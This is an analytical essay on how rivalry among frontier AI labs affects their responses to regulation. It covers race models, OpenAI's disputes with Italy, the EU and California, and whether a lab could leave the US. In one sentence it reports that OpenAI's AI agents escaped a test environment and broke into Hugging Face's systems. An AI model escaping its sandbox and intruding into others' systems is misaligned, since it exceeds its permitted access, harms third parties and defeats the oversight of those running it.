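# How competition between AI labs shapes their responses to government restrictions

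## What a lab can do about a restriction, and how rivals change the choice

Frontier labs are companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability available. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI; Alibaba and DeepSeek are among their closest Chinese competitors. Since 2023, governments have begun to limit what these companies may build, release, sell or move abroad, through statutes, orders and sometimes only official requests. A lab that faces a restriction has to consider both the officials behind it and its competitors, which may not face the same restriction. Obeying can slow the lab relative to those competitors, and so can most ways of escaping the restriction.

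The leading labs' models are closely matched. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, reported Elo ratings based on people's votes between competing models. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, with Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424) further behind. By the usual formula, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters prefer Anthropic's model about 53 times in 100.

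The labs compete for many of the same customers, a small pool of researchers, investors' money, and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models). Compute is the largest expense. The biggest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to the June 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. FutureSearch, which compared the labs on compute and staff, noted that Google has its own chips and needs no outside cloud, while OpenAI and Anthropic run on other companies' machines. Success in one of these contests helps a lab in the others, because a better model wins customers, their money pays for compute, and researchers like to work where the compute is.

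Labs' leads are also short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch's composite index of model capability for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the next-longest lead at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported from the same data that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A lab's relative position, meaning how many months of progress separate it from its rivals, can therefore change during a single regulatory review.

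### Restrictions and responses

A lab's response depends heavily on whom the restriction binds. A single-firm restriction binds one lab but not its rivals. The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 was of this kind. In the middle of that month, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first in a major evaluation but noted that it was "not currently available for use". A general restriction binds every lab in a jurisdiction, though perhaps not foreign ones. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 come close to this because they cover large developers as a class. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that these laws centre on safety frameworks, the published policies in which labs describe how they test for dangers and respond to them.

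A market-access rule, such as the EU's AI Act, applies to anyone who sells in a place, wherever the seller has its offices. A lab that moves its headquarters out of that place is still bound by the rule unless it also stops selling there. The categories can overlap, since a state law may bind every large developer through its sales in the state.

Faced with any of these, a lab has seven broad options, and it can pursue several at once:

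- Comply. The lab does what the rule requires and absorbs the cost. Quiet compliance seldom makes news, so a collection of well-known disputes will overstate how often labs resist.
- Comply while objecting. It obeys, argues in public that the rule is wrong, and keeps its other options open.
- Bargain. It negotiates over scope, timing or exemptions, usually with something to offer, such as early access for government testers.
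- Sue. It asks a court to suspend or strike down the rule. With leads as short as seven weeks, an early injunction may matter more than the final judgment.
- Lobby. It tries to change the rule before or after adoption. This can mean a weaker rule, a federal law that overrides the states (preemption), or a wider rule that catches its rivals too.
- Withhold a product from a market. It forgoes the customers there, and any competitor that stays can serve them.
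- Relocate. It moves its headquarters, staff, chips, money or models to another jurisdiction to get out from under the rule.

### Counting the cost in months

A lab can compare these options by subtracting its rival's delay from its own. A positive result means the lab's position relative to its rival worsens. The examples below assume, for illustration, that a rule delays a lab by one month and relocation delays it by twelve.

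| Illustrative case | Ground lost to domestic rivals | Ground lost to foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|
| The rule binds one lab, which obeys | 1 − 0 = 1 month | 1 − 0 = 1 month |
| The rule binds all domestic labs, which obey | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 month |
| The rule binds all labs everywhere | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| One lab relocates to escape a rule on itself alone | 12 − 0 = 12 months | 12 − 0 = 12 months |
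| One lab relocates to escape a rule on all domestic labs | 12 − 1 = 11 months | 12 − 0 = 12 months |

If a rule applies to only one lab, obeying it sets that lab back against its rivals, who can keep working during the month it loses. Moving would also set it back, because rivals would have twelve months to work. A lab with no competitors could treat either delay as a postponed sale.

The rival's delay is the same whether the lab obeys the rule or moves, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. That choice depends on the lab's own delay, which here is one month for obeying and twelve for moving. Whether the rule binds anyone else therefore changes how hard the lab has reason to fight it, but not whether leaving is worthwhile. On this measure, relocation is worthwhile only when the rule would delay the lab more than the move would. A permanent rule that slowed a lab's progress by a tenth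 would delay it by 1.2 months a year and would take ten years to equal the twelve-month move. Moving to avoid a market-access rule is even worse for a lab that keeps selling in the market, because it bears both the twelve-month delay from moving and the one-month delay from the rule.

A one-month delay is more than half the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, so a leader could lose its place under even a short rule that applied only to it. A twelve-month delay is about as long as GPT-4's exceptional lead. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. A rule that delayed all American labs by one month would reduce that average lead to six months, whereas a leading American lab that spent twelve months on a move would end up five months behind the best Chinese models. Open-weight models, which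 anyone can download, have been closer, and Epoch AI put them four months behind the best closed models in 2026.

The subtraction leaves out what a lost month is worth, which depends on how heavily the market rewards arriving early. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize. Each lab's odds depend only on the differences between arrival dates, so they would not change if every lab arrived a month earlier. In the main version, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan's formula gives a lab one month behind two level rivals a 31.7 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 33.3 per cent if all three were level. A lab twelve months behind has about a 17 per cent chance. Gan chose this sensitivity to arrival dates to reproduce an assumed speed of racing and did not estimate it from market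 data. A one-month delay could decide the outcome in a market where the first lab to arrive takes the whole prize.

The effect of a delay also depends on what the rule delays. If a lab must postpone a release but can continue its research, it loses sales but perhaps little technical progress. A halt to training directly slows technical progress. A lab that complains of "a month's delay" may mean either a late release or a pause in training.

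### When each lab would accept the rule if the others had to

If every lab would rather follow a rule that binds them all than race without one, but none will hold back alone, they face what economists call a collective action problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They define it as a situation in which all parties would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. In their paper, cooperating means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety. Here, it can mean accepting the delay a restriction causes.

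The definition covers two situations that call for different remedies. Suppose two labs each get a payoff of 4 if both comply and 2 if both evade, while a lab that complies when the other evades gets 0. Which situation they are in depends on the payoff from evading when the other complies. If that payoff is 3, the game is a Stag Hunt. A lab does best to comply if its rival complies, and it will comply if it thinks the chance of that is above two thirds. If the payoff is 5, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a lab gains by evading whatever its rival does.

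In the Stag Hunt, a lab will comply if it has credible assurance that the rule covers everyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lab gains even more from cheating when it knows its rivals are complying, so the rule needs inspection and penalties. Labs in either game can sincerely ask for a general restriction, because they do better if all comply than if all evade it, so no one can tell from the request alone which game they are in.

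In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but the signatories' words fit a Stag Hunt equally well.

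Gan's model is the harder game. At the pace that would be best for the three labs jointly, each would still gain by speeding up, so a voluntary pledge would not hold. Gan measures this pressure by how much an extra month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of catastrophe risk, before a lab will accept the delay. The required reduction is 0.083 for a lab in the race and 0.0025 under a rule that moves all the labs together, about one thirty-third as much. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize, and the rest comes from each lab counting only its own share of the danger its speed adds.

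Askell and her co-authors list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain if they do, a small loss to a lab that cooperates alone, a small gain to a lab that exploits the others, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. A restriction on a single firm works against these conditions because it forces that lab to cooperate alone. A general restriction with penalties raises trust and reduces the gain from cheating. Askell and her co-authors explain in the same way why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and market forces make these companies bear more of the losses from failure.

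Their argument rests on assumptions that they state openly. They assume at least a moderate advantage to moving first, though they concede that late entrants often do better in other industries. They treat companies as pure profit-seekers in order to examine a bad case, though they do not believe this is accurate. They also reduce a range of conduct to two choices and assume that each company can see what the other has done. A further premise, that AI companies "can generally relocate easily", now looks doubtful. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US executive branch could easily use export controls to stop a frontier lab from leaving.

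### What the race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the standard formal account, models several teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

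When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. With maximum capability and enmity both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the safety level falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If two teams have an enmity of one half, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

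In the two-team case, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent when capabilities are public knowledge. The strongest team then takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. The model contains no government, but this result bears directly on restrictions. A rule that applies to only one lab forces that lab to use its lead on caution, whereas a higher safety level imposed equally on all teams would lower every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

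Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins outright, that only the winner's precautions matter and that each team chooses its safety level once. The main objection is to the last assumption, because real labs watch each other and adjust for years. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. If the risk is high, racing cannot last, and the leader slows out of self-interest with no government involved. If the risk is in between, racing and pacing are both stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do, much as in the Stag Hunt.

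Competing firms can still show restraint, even if they care only about profit, but they must see and fear the danger and be able to observe each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his co-authors reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model cannot respond to each other. On this point, Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide for a government that wants labs to slow down together, since real labs do respond to one another and disclosure lets them respond sooner.

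There is little direct evidence on behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it carried a growing chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The data did not support either of the study's preregistered predictions, that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful and that players' taste for risk would predict their choices. In later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after an opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, though that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Because the players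 were individuals competing for small stakes, the study lends only modest support to the idea that people in a race copy a rival's risks.

### Telling pressure from pretext

A lab has reason to cite competition against a restriction, whether or not competition is its real motive. The argument sounds better than a complaint about cost, and it appeals to officials who already worry about China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who ruled out a pause in September 2026 because "the Chinese won't pause". In the same article, the New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. The charge is serious but doesn't establish the motive, since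 a company could want a national limit on the pace of AI development and still dislike a state audit.

Private documents are better evidence of competitive pressure than public statements. If executives' messages, leaked or released in a lawsuit, are mostly about a competitor's launch date, the pressure was probably real. The competitor may have mattered little if the messages are mostly about legal fees or a politician's goodwill. Even private messages may not be candid, because executives know that a court may one day read their email.

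Costly actions are also stronger evidence of a lab's intentions than warnings. A threat to leave a country costs almost nothing, unlike a signed lease abroad or a forgone contract. Claims that restraint is impossible should likewise be judged against what labs do. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No rule required its rivals to pause too. A partial pause after an accident is much less than a sustained slowdown, but it shows that a leading lab can stop some work alone.

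The best evidence of why a lab objects to a rule is how it responds once the rule also binds its rivals. If it drops its objection, competition was probably the reason. Expense, legal exposure or a belief that the rule is bad are likelier reasons if it keeps objecting just as hard. Governments have seldom tested this by limiting the speed of development for all labs. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord six AI and chip companies signed later that month was voluntary, and Gan points out that it sets no limit on how fast they develop.

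A lab can always object to a domestic rule on the grounds that it doesn't bind foreign rivals, but the strength of that objection depends on how much the rule costs. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the cost of a set of safety tests at about $25 million for a large lab, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train a next-generation model. The tests would therefore cost at most 0.1 per cent as much as the training. A lab that says such a rule would make it lose the race has to show how the rule would delay it by months.

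## OpenAI's warnings that it might leave the EU and California

OpenAI has come close to threatening to leave three times. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might cease operating in the EU. In August 2024 it warned that a California bill would drive engineers, and perhaps companies, out of the state. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California. OpenAI stayed each time. It did once withdraw a product from Italy, for four weeks in the spring of 2023, because a regulator had ordered it to stop handling Italians' data.

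### Italy, March and April 2023

On 20 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, received a report of a data breach affecting ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Eleven days later, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, the Garante imposed an immediate temporary limit on OpenAI's use of Italians' data, partly because the company had told users too little about what it did with that data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. Other companies' chatbots could keep serving Italians because the order applied only to OpenAI, although the privacy law behind it applies to everyone.

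On 12 April the regulator set out its terms and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet them (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI had to keep out children under 13, and older minors without their parents' consent. By 15 May it also had to run a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the web about its use of personal data in training. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, two days before the main deadline. By then OpenAI had published a page explaining which personal data it trains on (Lewis Silkin, 2023) and had given people a form for opting out (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review*, 2023). OpenAI said it had "addressed or clarified the issues" (Fortune, 2023). The regulator's review continued through a European task force.

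OpenAI could meet these terms at little expense, with web pages, forms, age checks and some advertising. It lost four weeks of business in one country, but the order did not stop it from training models anywhere. A company with no competitors would probably have accepted the same terms, so the episode is weak evidence about the effect of competition. It is better evidence of how OpenAI responds when a European regulator actually closes a market to it.

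### The EU, May 2023

On 24 May, less than four weeks after ChatGPT's return to Italy, Altman spoke to reporters on the sidelines of an event at University College London while touring Europe. The EU was still drafting its AI Act, and one version might have classed large general models such as GPT-4 as "high risk" and so imposed extra safety requirements on them. Altman said OpenAI would try to comply. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes him as adding, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating". His reason was that "there are technical limits to what's possible". He also called the law "not inherently flawed" and said the details mattered. Eight days earlier he had asked the US Congress for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems.

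European politicians treated the remark as a threat. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for internal markets, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained", according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, said legislators would not be "blackmailed by American companies". By 26 May Altman was saying OpenAI had no plans to leave.

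The AI Act regulates access to the EU market, and OpenAI was already based outside the EU, so Altman was talking about withholding a product. Doing so would have spared OpenAI the Act's duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight, but it would also have left Europe to competitors. The Decoder (2023) dismissed the idea at the time, judging that OpenAI would not give up a market of over 500 million people to Google. The outlet cited no inside knowledge, but its reasoning is sound. Google would have faced the same Act, and if it had found a way to comply, it would have had the customers to itself. GPT-4 was then two months into its year as the leading model, so OpenAI had the product that Europeans would have missed most and also the most business to lose.

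Competition thus explains the retreat better than it explains the warning. Altman said he objected to the "high risk" label and its technical demands, not that the Act would help a rival. Gideon Futerman, a student protesting outside the event, said Altman had told him OpenAI "isn't a player" in the AI race. Futerman did not believe it, and a chief executive's remark to a protester is poor evidence of company strategy. Still, Altman's own words do not support attributing the threat to fear of rivals.

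OpenAI had by then been making the same objection in private for almost a year. In June 2023 TIME published documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022 and, according to the official record, worried that the law would class general-purpose systems as high risk by default. In September 2022 the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company argued, but conceded that people could use the model for high-risk purposes.

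In the paper, OpenAI asked legislators to scrap an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It proposed relying on the Act's labelling duties instead. It also asked to be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first. Finally, it asked for exemptions in education and employment, so that drafting a job description, or drafting an exam question for a teacher to check, would not count as high risk.

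OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk or contain the disputed amendment. It put "foundation models", meaning powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, in a separate category with fewer duties. Providers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its overview and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

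The vote came three weeks after Altman's remark, but it would be a mistake to credit the remark. OpenAI had sent its detailed requests eight months before he spoke. Google and Microsoft, both far larger, had also lobbied for a lighter burden on the companies that build general models, and wanted the strictest duties to fall on those who put a model to a high-risk use. Their agreement also counts against rivalry as the motive. Three competitors that object to the same rule are more likely to be worried about its cost than about their positions relative to one another. Altman's public warning drew two public refusals and seems to have added nothing to the private lobbying. (The Act's later code of practice put a different choice to the labs, whether to sign.)

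### California's SB 1047, August 2024

In August 2024, OpenAI warned that others might leave California over Senate Bill 1047, not that it would leave itself, although press coverage tended to blur this. The bill, written by the state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reports that developers would have had to test such models, limit any significant risks they found, write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down completely. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year.

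OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) argued that the bill would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Kwon also quoted with approval Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, who had written of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. He did not say that OpenAI would do either.

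Most of the letter was about who should regulate. Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers were national security matters for federal agencies, and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the country's lead. He named China as the competitor and mentioned no American lab. This fits the bill's scope, since SB 1047 would have bound Google and Meta as well as OpenAI and was unlikely to put OpenAI behind either company. The only competitive argument left was about foreign rivals, and the letter does not estimate the delay or expense that would have put OpenAI behind those rivals.

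Wiener called the prospect of companies fleeing a "tired argument". He pointed out that his bill, SB 1047, would still apply to any business that offered its services to Californians, even one headquartered elsewhere. If OpenAI had moved its head office and all its staff to Texas but kept selling ChatGPT in Los Angeles, the bill would still have required the safety plan, the shutdown capability and the annual audit. Incorporating in another state, the first of Lofgren's two possibilities, was a smaller step and would not have exempted OpenAI either.

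Her second possibility, not releasing models in California, was a way for a company to avoid a law based on sales, at least if it had also moved out of the state. But it meant losing the state's customers to any rival willing to hire an auditor. That would have been an odd choice for a company whose letter called California home to "AI's biggest players" and to many of the industry's leading researchers.

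Wiener's reply doesn't fully answer Kwon's claim about engineers, because people can leave a state even if its law still applies to their employer's product. If SB 1047 had made AI work in California slower or legally riskier, some founders might have started their companies elsewhere. But moving would have given an engineer little legal relief. A start-up outside California would also have come under the bill once it trained a model above the $100 million threshold and sold it to Californians, and below that threshold the bill's duties would not have applied in California either.

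The bill passed the state Senate 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, as OpenAI and many others had wanted. Eight members of Congress had urged him to veto it, Nancy Pelosi had called it "ill informed", and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had argued that it would hurt small developers. Start-ups and venture capitalists also opposed it, and other labs had opposed at least an earlier version. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reports that OpenAI "echoed" critics' earlier warnings of an exodus. Newsom may have considered the threat of departures, but OpenAI's letter came late in a large campaign against the bill.

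A year later the California legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's replacement bill, SB 53, which followed the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office. The bill was awaiting Newsom's decision in September 2025, when the possibility of OpenAI leaving California first came up, in a dispute that had little to do with AI safety law.

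### The restructuring, 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm to raise money from investors such as Microsoft. By 2024 it wanted to put a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit business with a stated public mission, at its centre. Two state attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, had the power to challenge the plan. Jennings opened her review in October 2024. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware News, 2025). Bonta ran a parallel investigation.

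Unlike the AI Act or SB 1047, this restriction applied to one company, and its competitors tried to use it to their advantage. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta asked Bonta to block the restructuring, according to the local news site SFist (2025). Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns xAI, fought it in court. The restructuring also had opponents with no commercial stake. Labour unions, charities and foundations petitioned Bonta in April 2025, and that month more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, wrote to both attorneys general (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*).

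In May OpenAI conceded that its nonprofit would keep control of the new company, but opposition continued. In September the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that executives had discussed leaving California as a "last-ditch" option if Bonta obstructed the restructuring. Investors had made about $19 billion of funding conditional on receiving shares in the new company. OpenAI denied the report, telling the San Francisco Chronicle that it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

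The denial and the report can both be true, since executives can discuss a move without planning one. The leak may have served as a threat that the company never had to acknowledge, or it may have come from someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI. The public evidence doesn't show which.

Leaving California looked like a poor way for OpenAI to escape state oversight. Jennings's review rested on Delaware law and would have continued wherever OpenAI had its offices. Bonta claimed authority over out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, so OpenAI would have had to move much more than its headquarters to avoid his jurisdiction. In a footnote to its 15 May letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) listed the scope of his office's powers and the choice between California and Delaware law among the disputed points. A complete departure might have strengthened the company's position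 in that dispute, but it would also have invited a lawsuit over charitable assets when investors wanted the matter closed.

Leaving California would have hurt OpenAI mostly in hiring. The company was spending millions on new offices in San Francisco, and employees who did not want to move could have looked for work at the other AI companies in the state. OpenAI later agreed, in a settlement with a regulator, that it had grown "in large part because California is its home", with access to the state's talent. That statement is weak evidence because OpenAI had reason to please the regulator, but Kwon had said much the same about California's researchers in 2024, when he was arguing against a California bill.

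### Money, control and rivals

Fear of rivals is a more plausible motive here than in the two earlier episodes, because the attorneys general could have cut OpenAI off from capital while its competitors kept spending. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*, losing the investors would have hurt OpenAI's plans for data centres and further AI development. When the restructuring was complete, Altman said that a stock market listing was the most likely path "given the capital needs that we'll have" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

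But the dispute was formally about who controls OpenAI and who profits from it, and those interests would exist even if labs weren't racing each other. Investors want shares that can pay out, and managers usually prefer a board that cannot easily overrule them. The May concession helps somewhat to separate these motives. Under pressure from the two attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, which people inside the company reportedly saw as a setback for Altman and his investors, but it kept the structure that released the money. So capital seems to have mattered more to it than formal control. Fear of falling behind in compute would explain that preference, but investors' desire for a return would explain it equally well.

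### The settlement and OpenAI's position now

After the earlier talk of leaving, Altman told Bonta in a call in mid-October 2025 that he wanted OpenAI to remain in California, and that he would neither leave nor sue if Bonta blocked the plan, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a later Wall Street Journal report. For months before that, OpenAI had presented itself as central to the state's economy, which the report described as a subtle hint about what California stood to lose. Daniel Lurie, the mayor of San Francisco, had also called Bonta to stress that the company was still in the city. Bonta had been ready to sue but decided against it once he had the company's commitments.

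The two sides signed a memorandum on 27 October (California Attorney General, 2025). Its first clause keeps the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California. Other clauses preserve the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and confirm that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, and Jennings announced the same decision in Delaware.

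OpenAI's hints that it might leave may have had some effect, since the agreement puts the company's location first, which suggests the state cared about it. But OpenAI gave ground on oversight, and according to the Journal, Altman's call helped bring about the deal because he ruled out leaving. If the possibility of leaving helped OpenAI in the negotiation, it was because the company could offer to give it up. Critics thought Bonta had settled for too little. Johnson and Sumagaysay reported in *OpenAI Just Cut a Deal With California* that experts and advocates thought the company could still exploit its charitable roots.

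OpenAI's commitment to California is firm but not absolute. The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone. But the headquarters clause is subject to the boards' duties under Delaware law and to the nonprofit's ability to pursue its mission. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice and a chance to review before it agrees to a move, but the agreement gives him no explicit power to refuse. OpenAI has also stayed in the EU market and is subject to SB 53 in California. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that in 2026 he and the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois safety laws went further and called on the leading labs to agree on a pace for developing more powerful models, with independent verification.

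## Whether a frontier lab could leave the United States and stay competitive

OpenAI's warnings concerned only one state and one foreign market. To escape federal control, it would have had to leave the country. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argued in its 2026 post that a frontier lab probably couldn't do so, because the president could use existing powers to stop the move, and a lab that managed to leave without its assets would soon fall behind its rivals.

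### How Washington could stop a move

Redwood Research reasons that to escape the US government's leverage, a lab would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property out of the country, including its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Moving only the head office would not be enough, because a lab headquartered in Toronto that still rented servers from Amazon or Microsoft would depend on companies that have to obey American orders.

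The president could stop a lab from moving its chips abroad under the Export Administration Regulations. These already cover AI chips, and he can change the list of controlled items by executive order. Taking a controlled item out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it, so the lab could not avoid the rules by keeping ownership of the chips. The US government has used the same regulations to restrict exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

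A different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), covers a lab's money and weights. It lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, provided there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Even a lab that left all its chips behind would have to deal with foreigners, if only to rent an office and open a bank account. The president can use either law without a vote in Congress, and people who defy orders under either can go to prison. Nationalising a lab would require Congress's consent, so Redwood Research expects the government to block departures some time before it takes over any lab, if it ever does either.

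The emergency law applies less clearly than the export regulations do, because it requires a threat from abroad and the departing company would be American. In its post, Redwood Research thinks that frontier AI outside US control would probably qualify, given how broadly the government has read the clause. It also thinks that a court ruling against President Trump's tariffs doesn't apply, because tariffs are taxes and an asset freeze is an outright restriction. A lab might still persuade a judge otherwise, but its accounts would be frozen while it fought the case.

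A lab could not leave in secret either, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. It would also have to move millions of AI chips out of large data centres that officials can easily watch, whereas the smugglers who get chips past US controls often move a few thousand at a time. Nvidia has built technology that verifies where a chip is. Banks, cloud companies and shipping firms that helped the lab would also break the law, so it would have to manage almost alone.

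A lab's researchers could instead abandon its assets. American law probably doesn't stop them from emigrating with their own savings and starting again. They would have to leave the model weights behind, and Redwood Research doubts they would remember enough to compete with the labs they left. If they took the weights illegally, officials would notice a highly capable model appearing abroad without the long training runs needed to produce it. Any international bank that wanted to keep its American business would have to refuse them, so even paying salaries would be hard. Chip manufacturers rely on US equipment and software, and the US government could threaten to cut off any that supplied the new company. The post makes one exception, for a lab already extremely far ahead of everyone else.

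How much a lab would leave behind depends on where its compute is, and there is little evidence on that. According to Redwood Research, Microsoft, Amazon and Google own most of the relevant data centres and have almost all of their AI capacity in the US. But Redwood Research found no good estimate for each lab, and the location of the suppliers' capacity is only a rough guide to where their customers' compute is. The argument would hold even if this picture were somewhat wrong, because a lab with half its chips in Norway would still need dollars and, in a few years, new chips.

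The president would also have to want to use these powers. Redwood Research compares a lab's departure to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects a public outcry that would push him to act. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative". The Biden administration had gone further with a rule, since withdrawn, that required companies to keep at least half their compute in the US. Moving to a friendly country would probably not protect the lab either. The US government has threatened allies to make them enforce its chip controls against China, and it used sanctions to force the EU to follow its policy on Iran.

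### Objections

Readers of the post pointed out that Washington has not been controlling AI very tightly. The Trump administration has let Nvidia sell chips to China, and companies are building large data centres in the Middle East. The author took this as weak evidence of a more permissive government, but thought these cases differed from a lab leaving the country. Chip sales earn money for American companies, and officials can defend them as a way to keep other countries dependent on American technology. Officials can also stop the sales later, but can't easily make a company return.

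Events in June 2026 support the author's argument. By then the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep the military and its contractors from using a supplier. The Commerce Department still ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The same administration could reject the lab as a supplier and also want to keep its technology from other countries.

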